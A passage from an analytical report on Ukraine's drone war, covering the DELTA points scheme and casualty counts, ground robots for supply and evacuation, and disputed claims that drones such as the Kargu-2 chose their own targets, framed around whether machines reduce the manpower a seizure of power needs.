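Recorded hits nearly doubled in five months, while the number of soldiers hit fell slightly. A large part of the growth may have come from drones destroying other drones. In August the Ukrainians hit nearly 24,000 multirotor and more than 35,000 fixed-wing drones, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026). If the total for August was between June's and the 257,264 recorded in October, about a quarter of August's targets were uncrewed. Shooting down drones is useful work, but it is a poor guide to how many soldiers drones have replaced, because much of it did not exist before both sides began flying so many of them.

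The casualty share is therefore the better measure of how much of the killing drones do. It is also the lower one.

### Videos and points

To claim a hit, a unit uploads its video to DELTA, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence-technology agency, check it. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), which carries a Washington Post report. In one case from April, the attack drone's video ended as the drone reached a running soldier, and a surveillance drone's video zoomed in on the body.

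Confirmed hits earn points, which units spend on drones and other equipment in an online shop. Brave1, the agency that checks the claims, also runs the shop, according to Averre (2026) in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*. Averre adds that a hit means only that the drone struck its target, not that it destroyed it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills* gives the early point values as six for killing a soldier, 20 for damaging a tank and 40 for destroying one. In autumn 2025 officials doubled the reward for a soldier, and they later made an enemy drone pilot worth twice as many points as an infantryman. The latest change, on 4 December 2026, favours air defence units that shoot down jet-powered attack drones, as Laichter (2026) reports in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*.

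The requirement for video should make it hard to invent hits, but the points can still affect the counts. Some of the effect is on the fighting itself. The ministry says that hits on soldiers rose measurably after it raised the points awarded for them, so the record may be accurate and still reflect what officials chose to reward. The scheme has also grown to include nearly 95 percent of drone units, and a unit that joins has a new reason to record hits it might once have ignored. Double counting is also possible, because two crews could each submit a genuine video of the same burning vehicle. On the day Farrell visited the crew near Kupiansk, teams from neighbouring brigades were attacking the same two abandoned armoured vehicles and competing for the footage.

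The most important bias in the drone share is that, for most of the scheme's history, an artillery crew that hit a truck had nothing to gain from filming it. The scheme began with drone strikes, then added reconnaissance flights and ground robots, and only later included snipers and some air defence, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system*. If officials worked out "over 90 percent" from recorded hits, that figure is probably too high.

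The ministry's own numbers also vary slightly. It announced more than 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in March, 31,530 in May and 30,246 in August, but its October series has figures two to four percent lower for each of those months. The ministry may have removed duplicates or left out the snipers' results.

A second Ukrainian count, the General Staff's estimate of Russian losses from all causes, allows a rough check. Militarnyi's *Russian Army Lost a Record 68,000 Troops in November* (2026) gives that estimate as 449,404 for the first eleven months of 2026, including 54,400 in October and 68,104 in November, which leaves 326,900 for January to September. DELTA recorded 273,911 soldiers killed or wounded by drones in those nine months, or 84 percent of the General Staff's figure.

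This is close to the outside estimates, but it is not independent confirmation. Both counts come from Ukraine, and the Latvian bureau does not explain how it arrived at its range. The match is also worse in the autumn. DELTA recorded 27,829 drone casualties in the first 25 days of October, and even if that pace held through the end of the month, the total would be only about 63 percent of the General Staff's figure. Verification may have lagged, or the General Staff's estimates may have risen for reasons largely unrelated to drones. Emil Kastehelmi of the Finnish analysis group Black Bird told the Washington Post that Ukraine's casualty reports do not separate the dead from the wounded, and that some of the wounded may return to the front.

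The same records could make it harder for soldiers to deliberately carry out orders slowly, as the troops in Seoul did. A DELTA module records Ukrainian drone crews' missions and has dashboards for every level of command from the company to the General Staff, so a crew that stopped flying would soon stand out. A crew that missed on purpose might go unnoticed, since by OSW's estimate 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets anyway, because of jamming and armour.

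### The drone forces and the rest of the army

The Unmanned Systems Forces had about 15,000 members in spring 2026. Brovdi told Reuters that they make up 2.5 percent of the armed forces, a share he wants to raise to 5 percent, and that they caused around a third of Russian losses over the previous year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian* (2026). Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that his crews hit 16,796 soldiers in October and 20,002 in November. Those figures are 31 and 29 percent of the General Staff's totals for Russian losses in those months, which roughly agrees with Brovdi's claim.

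If 15,000 people are 2.5 percent of the armed forces, the total is about 600,000. President Volodymyr Zelensky put it at 880,000 in January 2025, perhaps because he included bodies such as the National Guard. The 80,000 people in drone operations are therefore 9 to 13 percent of the force, and they probably cause around four fifths of Russian casualties.

This comparison overstates the productivity of drone crews, which appears to be many times that of other soldiers. Critics say Brovdi's units get more resources than the rest of the army. The crews also depend on soldiers who make few kills, such as those holding the trenches that keep Russian infantry away from the pilots' dugouts.

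Drone crews also seem to die less often. Brovdi's old brigade, the 414th, claims responsibility for about a sixth of Russian losses, and he has put its own deaths in the full-scale war at 79, according to bigmir)net's *Бровді оприлюднив дані про втрати серед "Птахів"* (2026). Brovdi has a reason to promote the brigade, and it was much smaller in the early years. The work is still dangerous, because Russia prioritizes killing drone pilots. Even so, 79 deaths in more than four years is very few for a unit that has done so much of the fighting.

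That matters because Ukraine has serious trouble getting people to serve. Fedorov told parliament in January 2026 that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for two million people who had avoided mobilisation. Farrell found that desertion was worst in the infantry, and that people who still volunteered were much more likely to choose drones. The Unmanned Systems Forces take advantage of this. According to their recruitment page, some units will consider experienced drone operators and other specialists who are absent without leave. Soldiers who deserted the infantry may be willing to return to fly drones, and that may help Ukraine as much as any reduction in the number of soldiers it needs.

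Russia is building a similar branch. Its defence minister announced the plan in December 2024, and the Unmanned Systems Forces formally came into being in November 2025. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) lists eight brigades whose place in the chain of command is known and several others whose place is unknown. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* forecasts about 190 battalions. If each has 300 to 500 people, that would be 57,000 to 95,000 soldiers, about as many as Ukraine has in drone operations now. Russia also plans to train a million drone specialists by 2030, though the national project for this covers civilian industry too. Its defence ministry has been recruiting university students with computer skills, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026),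 a Politico reprint.

None of this has reduced Russia's need for infantry. Vladimir Putin said in September 2025 that more than 700,000 Russian troops were at the front. The Latvian bureau estimated that each month in 2025 Russia brought in 30,000 to 35,000 men and had over 25,000 killed or seriously wounded, so most of the new men replaced casualties.

### Replacing soldiers or replacing guns

How much Ukraine's drones have reduced the army's need for soldiers depends on what the drones replaced. One account is that they do the work of soldiers, so the army can manage with fewer. Another is that they do the work of artillery, and soldiers have moved from gun crews to drone crews.

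The history of Ukraine's strike drones suggests that they replace artillery more than soldiers. Ukraine ran desperately short of shells, especially after American aid stopped arriving in late 2023, and according to Kyiv Post's explainer, that shortage drove the development of strike drones. A 155-millimetre shell costs about ten times as much as an FPV drone. The pilots' careers often fit this account. One of those interviewed for *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* was an artilleryman whose superiors gave him a cheap Chinese drone and ordered him to learn to fly it. The man who armed the drones near Kupiansk was an assault soldier until he was seriously wounded, and he returned to do a less physically demanding job. These soldiers changed jobs, and the army still has to feed them, pay them and keep them willing to serve.

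The best evidence for the other account comes from OSW, which cites Ukrainian military sources. They say that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that once needed dozens of men in trenches. The size of the saving depends on who is counted. If the dozen are all pilots, and each needs two colleagues who don't fly, the total is 36, which is also in the dozens. The men in the trenches had cooks and drivers behind them too, so drones probably still reduce the number of people needed, but by less than the comparison suggests.

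Ukraine's shortage of soldiers has not obviously eased as production has risen from about 2.2 million drones in 2024 towards the five or six million systems expected in 2026. OSW wrote of a "mobilisation crisis" in October 2025. In United24 Media's *Ukraine's drone commander says three eliminated Russian battalions a day*, from January 2026, Brovdi gives manpower and the outlook for mobilisation as reasons to pull people back from the front and strike harder from a distance. This suggests that drones are not replacing soldiers on a large scale, although heavy losses and poor recruitment could hide a real saving. Without drones, Ukraine might have needed many more infantrymen than it could find, and might have lost the ground. Drones probably let Ukraine hold its front with too few infantry, but did not let it manage with a smaller army.

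Mykhailo Drapatyi, the current commander-in-chief, said in early December 2026 that Ukrainian losses had fallen by 25 percent since July. In Militarnyi's *Personnel Losses Fallen by 25% Since July* (2026), he attributes the fall to better commanders, better protection and a fairer distribution of reinforcements, which used to go without limit to assault regiments and now go to the units that hold the line. He mentions the infantry's own drones only as one of the things his staff looked at when deciding where to send men.

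After several years and millions of drones, holding the line is still mostly the work of soldiers on foot. The navigator near Kupiansk, whose crew had more than 150 drones in its dugout, told Farrell that "we can't just park a drone there" to defend a line of trees, and that the crew would not achieve much without someone physically sitting among them. Russian infantry tends to attack in snow and fog, when visibility for drones is poor, and a few men who slip through can take an empty trench. Ukraine has begun to use ground robots for supply and some assaults, but a captured position usually still needs people in it. Of the jobs on the list of what a seizure of power requires, holding a position is closest to occupying a building.

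## Supply, evacuation and assault by Ukraine's ground robots

Bringing water, food, ammunition and batteries to the infantry in Ukraine's trenches has become one of the most dangerous jobs in the war. Since 2025 Ukraine has handed much of it to ground robots, small vehicles on wheels or tracks that an operator usually drives by remote control from a safer place. Robots also bring back wounded soldiers and occasionally attack Russian positions. They are a better test than attack drones of whether machines reduce an army's need for people, because attack drones largely took over the work of artillery, while a robot hauling water does something a soldier might otherwise have to do on foot.

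### The last stretch to the trench

Large trucks carry supplies for a Ukrainian position only as far as a distribution point in the rear. Soldiers traditionally moved them from there in pickups, then on all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally on their own backs, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). The loads shrank at every transfer, and Russian reconnaissance could spot patterns in the traffic. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions.

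Ground robots cover the last stretch to the trench, where the risk to ordinary vehicles is too high. Some models carry 200 to 300 kilograms, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). Large aerial drones do similar work and bring some of the most forward positions almost all their food, water and ammunition.

### Missions per month

Ukraine's defence ministry publishes a monthly count, taken from DELTA, of supply and evacuation missions by ground robots. The table's figures for January to August come from Meanwhile in Ukraine. September's figure comes from Pressorg24's *Более 200 тысяч миссий за 11 месяцев* (2026), a repost of a UNN story. October's comes from Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), and November's from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*.

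| Month (2026) | Missions | Change on previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | +6% |
| March | 9,072 | +14% |
| April | 11,028 | +22% |
| May | 14,059 | +27% |
| June | 16,664 | +19% |
| July | 19,940 | +20% |
| August | 25,143 | +26% |
| September | 28,491 | +13% |
| October | 31,398 | +10% |
| November | 31,769 | +1% |

The ministry puts the total for the eleven months at 203,019, which matches the table to within 20 missions.

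Between January and August the monthly mission count grew by a factor of 3.35, a doubling time of about four months if growth was steady. From August to November it rose by only 26 percent, a doubling time of about nine months. Hardly any of that rise came in November. That month is a day shorter than October, but even the daily average rose by less than 5 percent. If missions had kept doubling every four months, Ukraine would have recorded about 42,000 in November.

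Mud may explain part of the slowdown, in which case growth should pick up when the ground freezes. Ukraine may also be running out of units that don't yet have robots. The number of units using them rose from 117 to 230 between January and May, according to Bidochko, while monthly missions per unit slipped from 64 to 61. The growth in missions therefore came from new users, and it has to slow once most units have robots.

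According to Farrell, units log their successful missions, which earn points as drone hits do. The count is therefore a fair guide to how many loads arrived, but not to how many robots set out. The ministry called the missions "combat and logistical" in *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March*, but its September release, *Robots at work* (2026), describes nearly the same numbers as supply and evacuation missions. The count may therefore include a few attacks. The March release also gives a count of about 2,900 for November 2025, so the monthly total has grown roughly elevenfold in a year.

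None of this shows how much of the whole army's work machines do. If every mission in November had been a delivery of 200 to 300 kilograms, the robots would have moved 6,400 to 9,500 tonnes. Calculating their share would also require the tonnage that people, pickups and aerial drones carried, which an army at war has good reason to keep secret.

### Shares in individual units

Some units report that robots handle most of their supply. Andrii Kupriianov, who commands a battalion in the 125th Heavy Mechanized Brigade, estimated in November that robots handled about 80 percent of frontline supply in the Third Army Corps, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). Bidochko reports that robots make up to 90 percent of deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment. The 3rd Assault Brigade, which belongs to the Third Army Corps, moved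 30 tonnes by robot in January 2025 and 300 tonnes a year later. Colonel Anatolii Kulykivskyi put the robots' share of that brigade's frontline supply at 70 percent, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

These units are not typical. The 21st is a regiment of specialists in uncrewed systems, and the 3rd Assault Brigade has a battalion for ground robots. At 200 to 300 kilograms a trip, the brigade's 300 tonnes would have taken 1,000 to 1,500 trips. That is equal to 13 to 20 percent of all the missions DELTA recorded in January 2026, when 117 units were using robots. Andrei Kushniarou, the commander of another battalion, said in June that most brigades had no working unit of robot specialists, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*. Farrell found that almost every brigade had a robot company or battalion by November, but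 many of those crews must still be learning.

The percentages also measure different things. Kupriianov's figure is a battalion commander's impression of a whole corps, and "up to 90 percent" is presumably the regiment's best result. All the percentages cover only the last stretch to the front. Trucks with drivers still carry supplies most of the way from the depot, so people could be doing most of the transport work even if robots made nine out of ten deliveries to the trenches.

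### Evacuating the wounded

The 3rd Assault Brigade says that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and dead. Bidochko describes one evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026, on a route that commanders considered too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The robot drove about 12 kilometres each way, which took 12 hours. A Russian FPV drone hit it and the operator briefly lost contact, but the wounded soldier survived. Another soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach him, and the seventh brought him out on a 64-kilometre trip. A commander probably wouldn't send a seventh team of stretcher-bearers after losing six, and the team probably wouldn't agree to go.

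Evacuating wounded soldiers by robot can still take a lot of people. *How Ukraine Is Replacing Human Soldiers With A Robot Army*, JL's repost of a 2025 article by the Forbes writer David Hambling, describes an evacuation in which a robot carried three wounded soldiers more than 16 kilometres. It took more than 50 people, including the robot's operator, drone pilots who tracked it and electronic-warfare specialists. Lyuba Shipovich of the Ukrainian charity Dignitas says in Small Wars Journal (2025) that evacuations also need artillery support and manoeuvres to distract the Russians. Most of those people can presumably work somewhere safer than the route, but the commander still needs all of them.

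### Three assaults

According to Bidochko, about 95 percent of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are supply runs or evacuations, and only 2 percent are combat. Robot attacks get far more attention than their small share of tasks would warrant.

In December 2024, the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard announced Ukraine's first assault using only ground robots and first-person-view (FPV) drones, against a Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv (Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*). Russian mortars and drones tried to stop the ground robots. The brigade said that none were destroyed but that some got stuck in difficult ground, including one carrying explosives to its target (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine conducts the first ever assault done exclusively with drones*). Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center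 for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Hambling that people controlled the whole attack remotely and that soldiers moved in to secure the position as soon as the robots had finished.

Hambling's figure of more than 50 people is for the evacuation, not this attack, but he also describes a typical crew for a combat robot. One person drives, another operates the weapon, and a two-person drone team watches from above and guides them, so four people replace one soldier. About 50 aerial drones took part in the Khartiia attack, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots*. Even if each pilot flew several drones one after another, the attack probably involved dozens of people.

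President Zelensky announced on 13 April 2026 that uncrewed systems alone had taken a Russian position for the first time in the war, according to Army Recognition's *Ukraine captures Russian position using only drones*. He said the defenders had surrendered and Ukraine had used no infantry and lost nobody. He did not say which operation he meant. 404 Media suggested he meant the Khartiia attack, but an attack by the 3rd Assault Brigade in the summer of 2025 fits at least as well, because it ended in a surrender (Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering*).

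Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields* describes a video of that attack. Several small, remotely controlled vehicles, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, approached a trench. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, and one of the vehicles rushed in and exploded while the others waited. Somebody in the trench then held up a piece of cardboard that read "We want to surrender", and two Russian soldiers came out and walked to the Ukrainian lines.

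Surrender to a robot is the closest Ukraine has come to arrest by machine, and a seizure of power depends partly on arrests. Three Russians later surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026, and Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, credited uncrewed systems with more than 100 surrenders over the winter, according to the Lowy Institute. But these prisoners gave themselves up because the alternative was probably death. A robot that threatens to blow up a trench would be of little use for arresting a politician who refuses to come out and whom the plotters want alive.

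The third attack was much larger, with 28 armed robots, but Russian drones defeated it, Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. If each robot had the four-person crew that Hambling describes, the attack would have involved 112 people, about as many as an infantry company. With two-person crews and shared drone cover, it would have involved somewhat more than 56. An infantry company caught in the open by Russian drones would have lost many of its soldiers, whereas the robots' crews could try again the next day. Axe thinks the failure won't matter much, since Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands and the next 28 might get through. He may be right, but the exchange favours the defender because an armed robot costs $10,000 to $30,000, many times the price of an FPV drone.

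Robots have done better in defence. In the summer of 2025, one robot with a heavy machine gun defended a contested intersection for 45 days, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). Aerial drones watched the area continuously and passed the positions of approaching Russians to the robot's operator. So a machine can sometimes hold ground, which the drone crew near Kupiansk thought impossible for theirs. But an intersection that drones can watch from above is easier to defend than a wood or a building, and keeping drones overhead for six weeks must have taken several crews working in shifts.

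### Mud, radio links and operators

A ground robot has to cross the craters, clay, undergrowth and rubble that an aerial drone flies over. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that infantry can climb, jump and wade past obstacles that stop wheels and tracks. One crew said it sent a second robot with a winch to free one stuck in mud, but the Russians destroyed the second robot. According to the Lowy Institute, one Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five because of rough ground and Russian drones. At that rate, a unit would make five trips for each one that DELTA records. Conditions vary a great deal, however. A robot company in the 92nd Assault Brigade reported in 2025 that it had lost only two vehicles in its last 60 missions, one of them through an operator's mistake.

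The operator steers by live video, so the connection has to work for the whole trip. Many early robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes are now 15 to 20 kilometres long or more, Bidochko writes. Hills, bad weather and jamming can all interrupt radio. A fibre-optic cable avoids this, but it limits the robot's range, and shrapnel can cut it. For longer distances, the army normally uses the satellite service Starlink. Even without interference, Starlink often cannot carry enough video from a combat robot, and Russia has been jamming its frequencies since mid-2026. If the video fails, the robot may be stranded in a crater or on an open road.

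Ukrainian commanders who send robots over long distances rely on Starlink, so they need the cooperation of its American owner, SpaceX, as well as that of their operators. Soldiers can carry ammunition on their backs without SpaceX's cooperation, so in this respect robots have increased the number of people who could stop an operation.

Ground robots need frequent replacement and repair. The chief executive of Tencore, a Ukrainian robot manufacturer, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that units have to modify practically every new robot before using it, often by adding cameras and a Starlink terminal. About 200 models are in circulation, spare parts are scarce, and a repair can take a month. The government planned to contract for 50,000 robots in 2026, but by mid-May units had ordered just over 3,000 through its online marketplace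 and received about 1,000, not counting those they bought directly.

Ukraine says that its forces hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that these losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for dangerous supply work again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The number is doubtful, since the General Staff's own tally since 2022 is 3,213.

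Bidochko finds that each additional machine generally needs another operator. A supply robot needs about one. A combat robot needs two, one to drive and one to shoot, plus a drone team. Software could take over some of this work, and in November 2026 a National Guard unit tried this with driving. Its troops scanned a route with a laser and built a three-dimensional map, and the robot then drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). The robot was autonomous only in following that route. Its crew spent the trip watching for mines and Russian drones, so the number of robots per operator did not change.

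Because mapping a route takes time, crews have a reason to reuse it. Kushniarou had already seen supply crews use one route for half a year, which he thought invited attacks by Russian drone pilots. Shelling can also change the ground after the scan.

Making the robots self-driving would probably not reduce the number of people needed by much. In one unit, a single robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours a trip. If that is typical, the missions recorded in November took about 156,000 hours of driving. At six hours a day for 25 days, an operator drives 150 hours, so roughly 1,000 operators could have driven them all. The real number must be higher, because many trips fail and because units often drive at night to avoid drones, so many operators have to work at once. But even 5,000 operators would be less than 1 percent of Ukraine's armed forces.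 Most of the people a robot fleet needs are probably repairers, planners and drone crews, and software that follows a mapped route does not replace them.

### A third of the infantry

"We will replace a third of soldiers with robots," Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, said in March 2026, as quoted by Kohanets in *Ground Robots Could Replace One-Third of Troops*. This is his corps' goal, not the whole army's. The Lowy Institute gives a more cautious version, in which units that make active use of robots could need up to 30 percent fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and up to 80 percent fewer at some later date. In 2024, the General Staff separately estimated that robots could reduce losses, rather than the number of soldiers needed, by up to 30 percent in the units they support.

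RAND argues that ground robots don't drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs, because people operate them remotely, although the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. This doesn't strictly contradict Biletskyi, who is talking about infantry at the front. A soldier who moves from a trench to a control room 15 kilometres away is no longer frontline infantry but still counts towards the army's personnel.

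Whether total staffing falls depends on what the robots replace. Moving the 3rd Assault Brigade's 300 tonnes a month on foot, at 20 kilograms a load, would take 15,000 trips, or 500 soldiers each making one trip a day. Robots that carry 250 kilograms and take five hours a trip would need about 40 operators, or 160 people if every operator needs three others for repairs, planning and drone cover. Even 160 people would be about two thirds fewer than on foot. But pickups like those used early in the war, carrying half a tonne and making two trips a day, would need only ten two-person crews, which is fewer people than the robots need.

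Russian drones have made pickup trucks too dangerous on many of these routes, so walking is now the more realistic comparison, and it supports Biletskyi's view. Some battlefield evidence also supports it. His corps says it regained 277 square kilometres in a recent operation, and Ukrainian commanders told Reuters that combining aerial drones with ground robots could help make up for the shortage of troops. Christopher Tuck of King's College London called the result a local success that did not change the course of the war.

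Robots could replace a third of the infantry only if they could do about a third of its work. Carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded may make up that share in some units, but people still clear trenches and buildings and hold most positions. The figure of 500 carriers also overstates the saving, because no Ukrainian brigade could have spared 500 soldiers to carry supplies. Without robots, a brigade would have moved far less than 300 tonnes, and the soldiers in the trenches would have run short of supplies.

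## Claims that weapons chose their own targets, from Libya to Ukraine

Nearly every drone and ground robot in the war in Ukraine has an operator who decides what to attack. News reports have described three incidents as possible exceptions to human control: a drone attack in Libya in 2020, a Ukrainian trial in 2024 and a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. In each, software reportedly chose the target after launch. That would matter a great deal to the argument from dependence, because a pilot can refuse to attack the person on his screen, but a crew that launches a self-targeting drone may never see that person.

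Four questions help in judging such claims. Who chose the target, and did they choose a particular truck or only an area to search for trucks? Could anyone call off the attack once the weapon was on its way? Is there any evidence beyond the manufacturer's word? And how often do such attacks happen?

Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces a 2021 statement in which the International Committee of the Red Cross explains that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose the specific target, nor the precise time or place" of the attack. Weapons that fit this definition, arguably including landmines, have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, can circle over an area for up to nine hours and dive on any air-defence radar it detects.

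The recent claims are about weapons that use a camera to recognise trucks or people. This is much harder than detecting a radar, which broadcasts a distinctive signal. Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons analyst quoted in Rešlová's case study, says that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

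In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The government forces had Turkish weapons, including the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives into its target. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself by camera.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers the year before. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Most of the headlines came from these two sentences in a 548-page report.

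The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. It also did not clearly say that any of the drones had attacked without an operator, since a drone that can work without a link to an operator may still have one. The panel's "or" also leaves it unclear which weapons hit which targets. The "significant casualties" mentioned in the next paragraph of its report seem to be Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, though some press coverage took them to be his soldiers.

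Experts disagreed about the passage. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that software had identified the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way, but pointed out that no outsider knew whether it had. He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle.

STM, the Turkish state-owned company that makes the drone, has given conflicting accounts of its autonomy. The company advertised that machine learning let the drone engage vehicles and people. After the UN report came out, STM's chief executive denied that the drone attacked autonomously and stressed that an operator has to press a button, EurAsian Times reported.

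The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, doubted that outsiders could determine whether the drones in Libya had chosen their own targets. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* points out that an autonomous drone looks just like a piloted one, and that taking it apart will not always reveal what it can do. The institute guessed that the drones could pick out moving objects on video but not much more. The Libyan case is therefore weak evidence. The panel also gave few technical details, and there is no public count of Kargu-2 attacks with or without an operator.

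### Software that finishes a pilot's attack

The most common form of autonomy in Ukraine is much better documented and much more limited. The TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, is a camera and small computer that fit on an ordinary FPV drone and provide terminal guidance over roughly the last 400 to 500 metres. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test that its reporters watched outside Kyiv. A pilot flew the drone manually and selected as its target an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car.

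A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The flight that Farrell timed near Kupiansk lasted about four minutes, so on a similar flight the software would be in control for less than a tenth of the time. A person still chooses the target, and the crew is no smaller. But the pilot loses some of the chance to change his mind. Once the software has locked on, he can stop the drone only if his radio link still works, and the module's main purpose is to hit the target when that link has failed.

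The Bumblebee is harder to classify. It is made by Swift Beat, a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The Khartiia Brigade, which carried out the robot assault near Lyptsi, described using it in March 2026. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), its software can tell a particular target apart from others in a database, lock onto it and guide the drone until it hits, with or without a pilot and under jamming. The brigade's description doesn't make clear whether "without a pilot" means that nobody steers the drone or that nobody chooses its target. The description does come from a user of the drone and not only from its manufacturer.

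Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, makes software that lets several drones work together. People choose the target, and the drones coordinate which of them attacks and when. A crew of three typically operates three drones. Three FPV crews flying one drone each would need at least nine people, so the software cuts staffing by about two thirds by letting one crew operate all three drones.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

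An FPV pilot depends on two radio signals, one carrying commands to the drone and one carrying video back. Both tend to fail near the target, because trees and hills block them as the drone descends and the enemy puts jammers beside whatever it wants to protect.

A jammer near the drone has a large advantage over a distant pilot, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, at least over open ground. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 200 metres from a jammer, the jammer is 50 times closer and, with a similar antenna, needs only 1/2,500 of the pilot's transmitting power to match the pilot's signal at the drone. Jammers of modest power can therefore protect a vehicle against a pilot with a much stronger transmitter, but they can do little against software that is already following the vehicle through the drone's camera.

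By August 2026 an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment had described drones that complete their missions after Russian jamming cuts the link (24 Kanal, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). Russia also faces jamming and has turned to similar technology. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) summarises a January New York Times report, which found both armies using drones that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own.

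Satellite navigation is also easy to jam. On longer flights, a drone can instead navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. A drone that can do this and also recognise objects has most of what it needs to attack without any link.

Ukraine's National Guard has mostly responded to jamming with fibre-optic cable rather than software. The cable keeps the pilot in control for the whole flight, but software looks more attractive for targets beyond the cable's reach.

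Both sides hunt drone pilots, which gives armies another reason to want autonomy. A pilot who has to stay within radio range for the whole flight is easier to find than a crew that launches a drone and leaves.

### A trial in "Terminator mode"

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a trial. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

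Kokhanovskyy said ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they attacked anything they found in a set area. Nobody could watch or recall them because there was "no connection to the drone at all", as he is quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

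If the account is accurate, software alone chose the targets, and no one could have called off the attack. But the account comes from a man who sells drones. The evidence that the drones killed these soldiers is that their bodies were later found in the area, and artillery and piloted drones must also have been killing people around Chasiv Yar that summer.

The result was not impressive either. Two soldiers and a truck would be at most three hits from ten drones, and OSW estimates that 20 to 40 percent of piloted FPV drone strikes destroy their targets. Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the trial. A Ukrainian commander quoted in InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування* (2026) said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

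People did make a crude decision in this trial, because somebody drew the area and judged that everyone inside it was an enemy. Gunners who shell a wood make a similar judgment without seeing whom they hit. A soldier could refuse to launch the drones on those terms, but attacking an area may be psychologically easier than killing a man on a screen, and so less likely to provoke a refusal.

### V2U and the drone in Zaporizhzhia

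Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that the V2U, a small Russian attack drone, could search for and select targets by itself. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, and it doesn't establish how often Russian crews let the drone choose its own targets.

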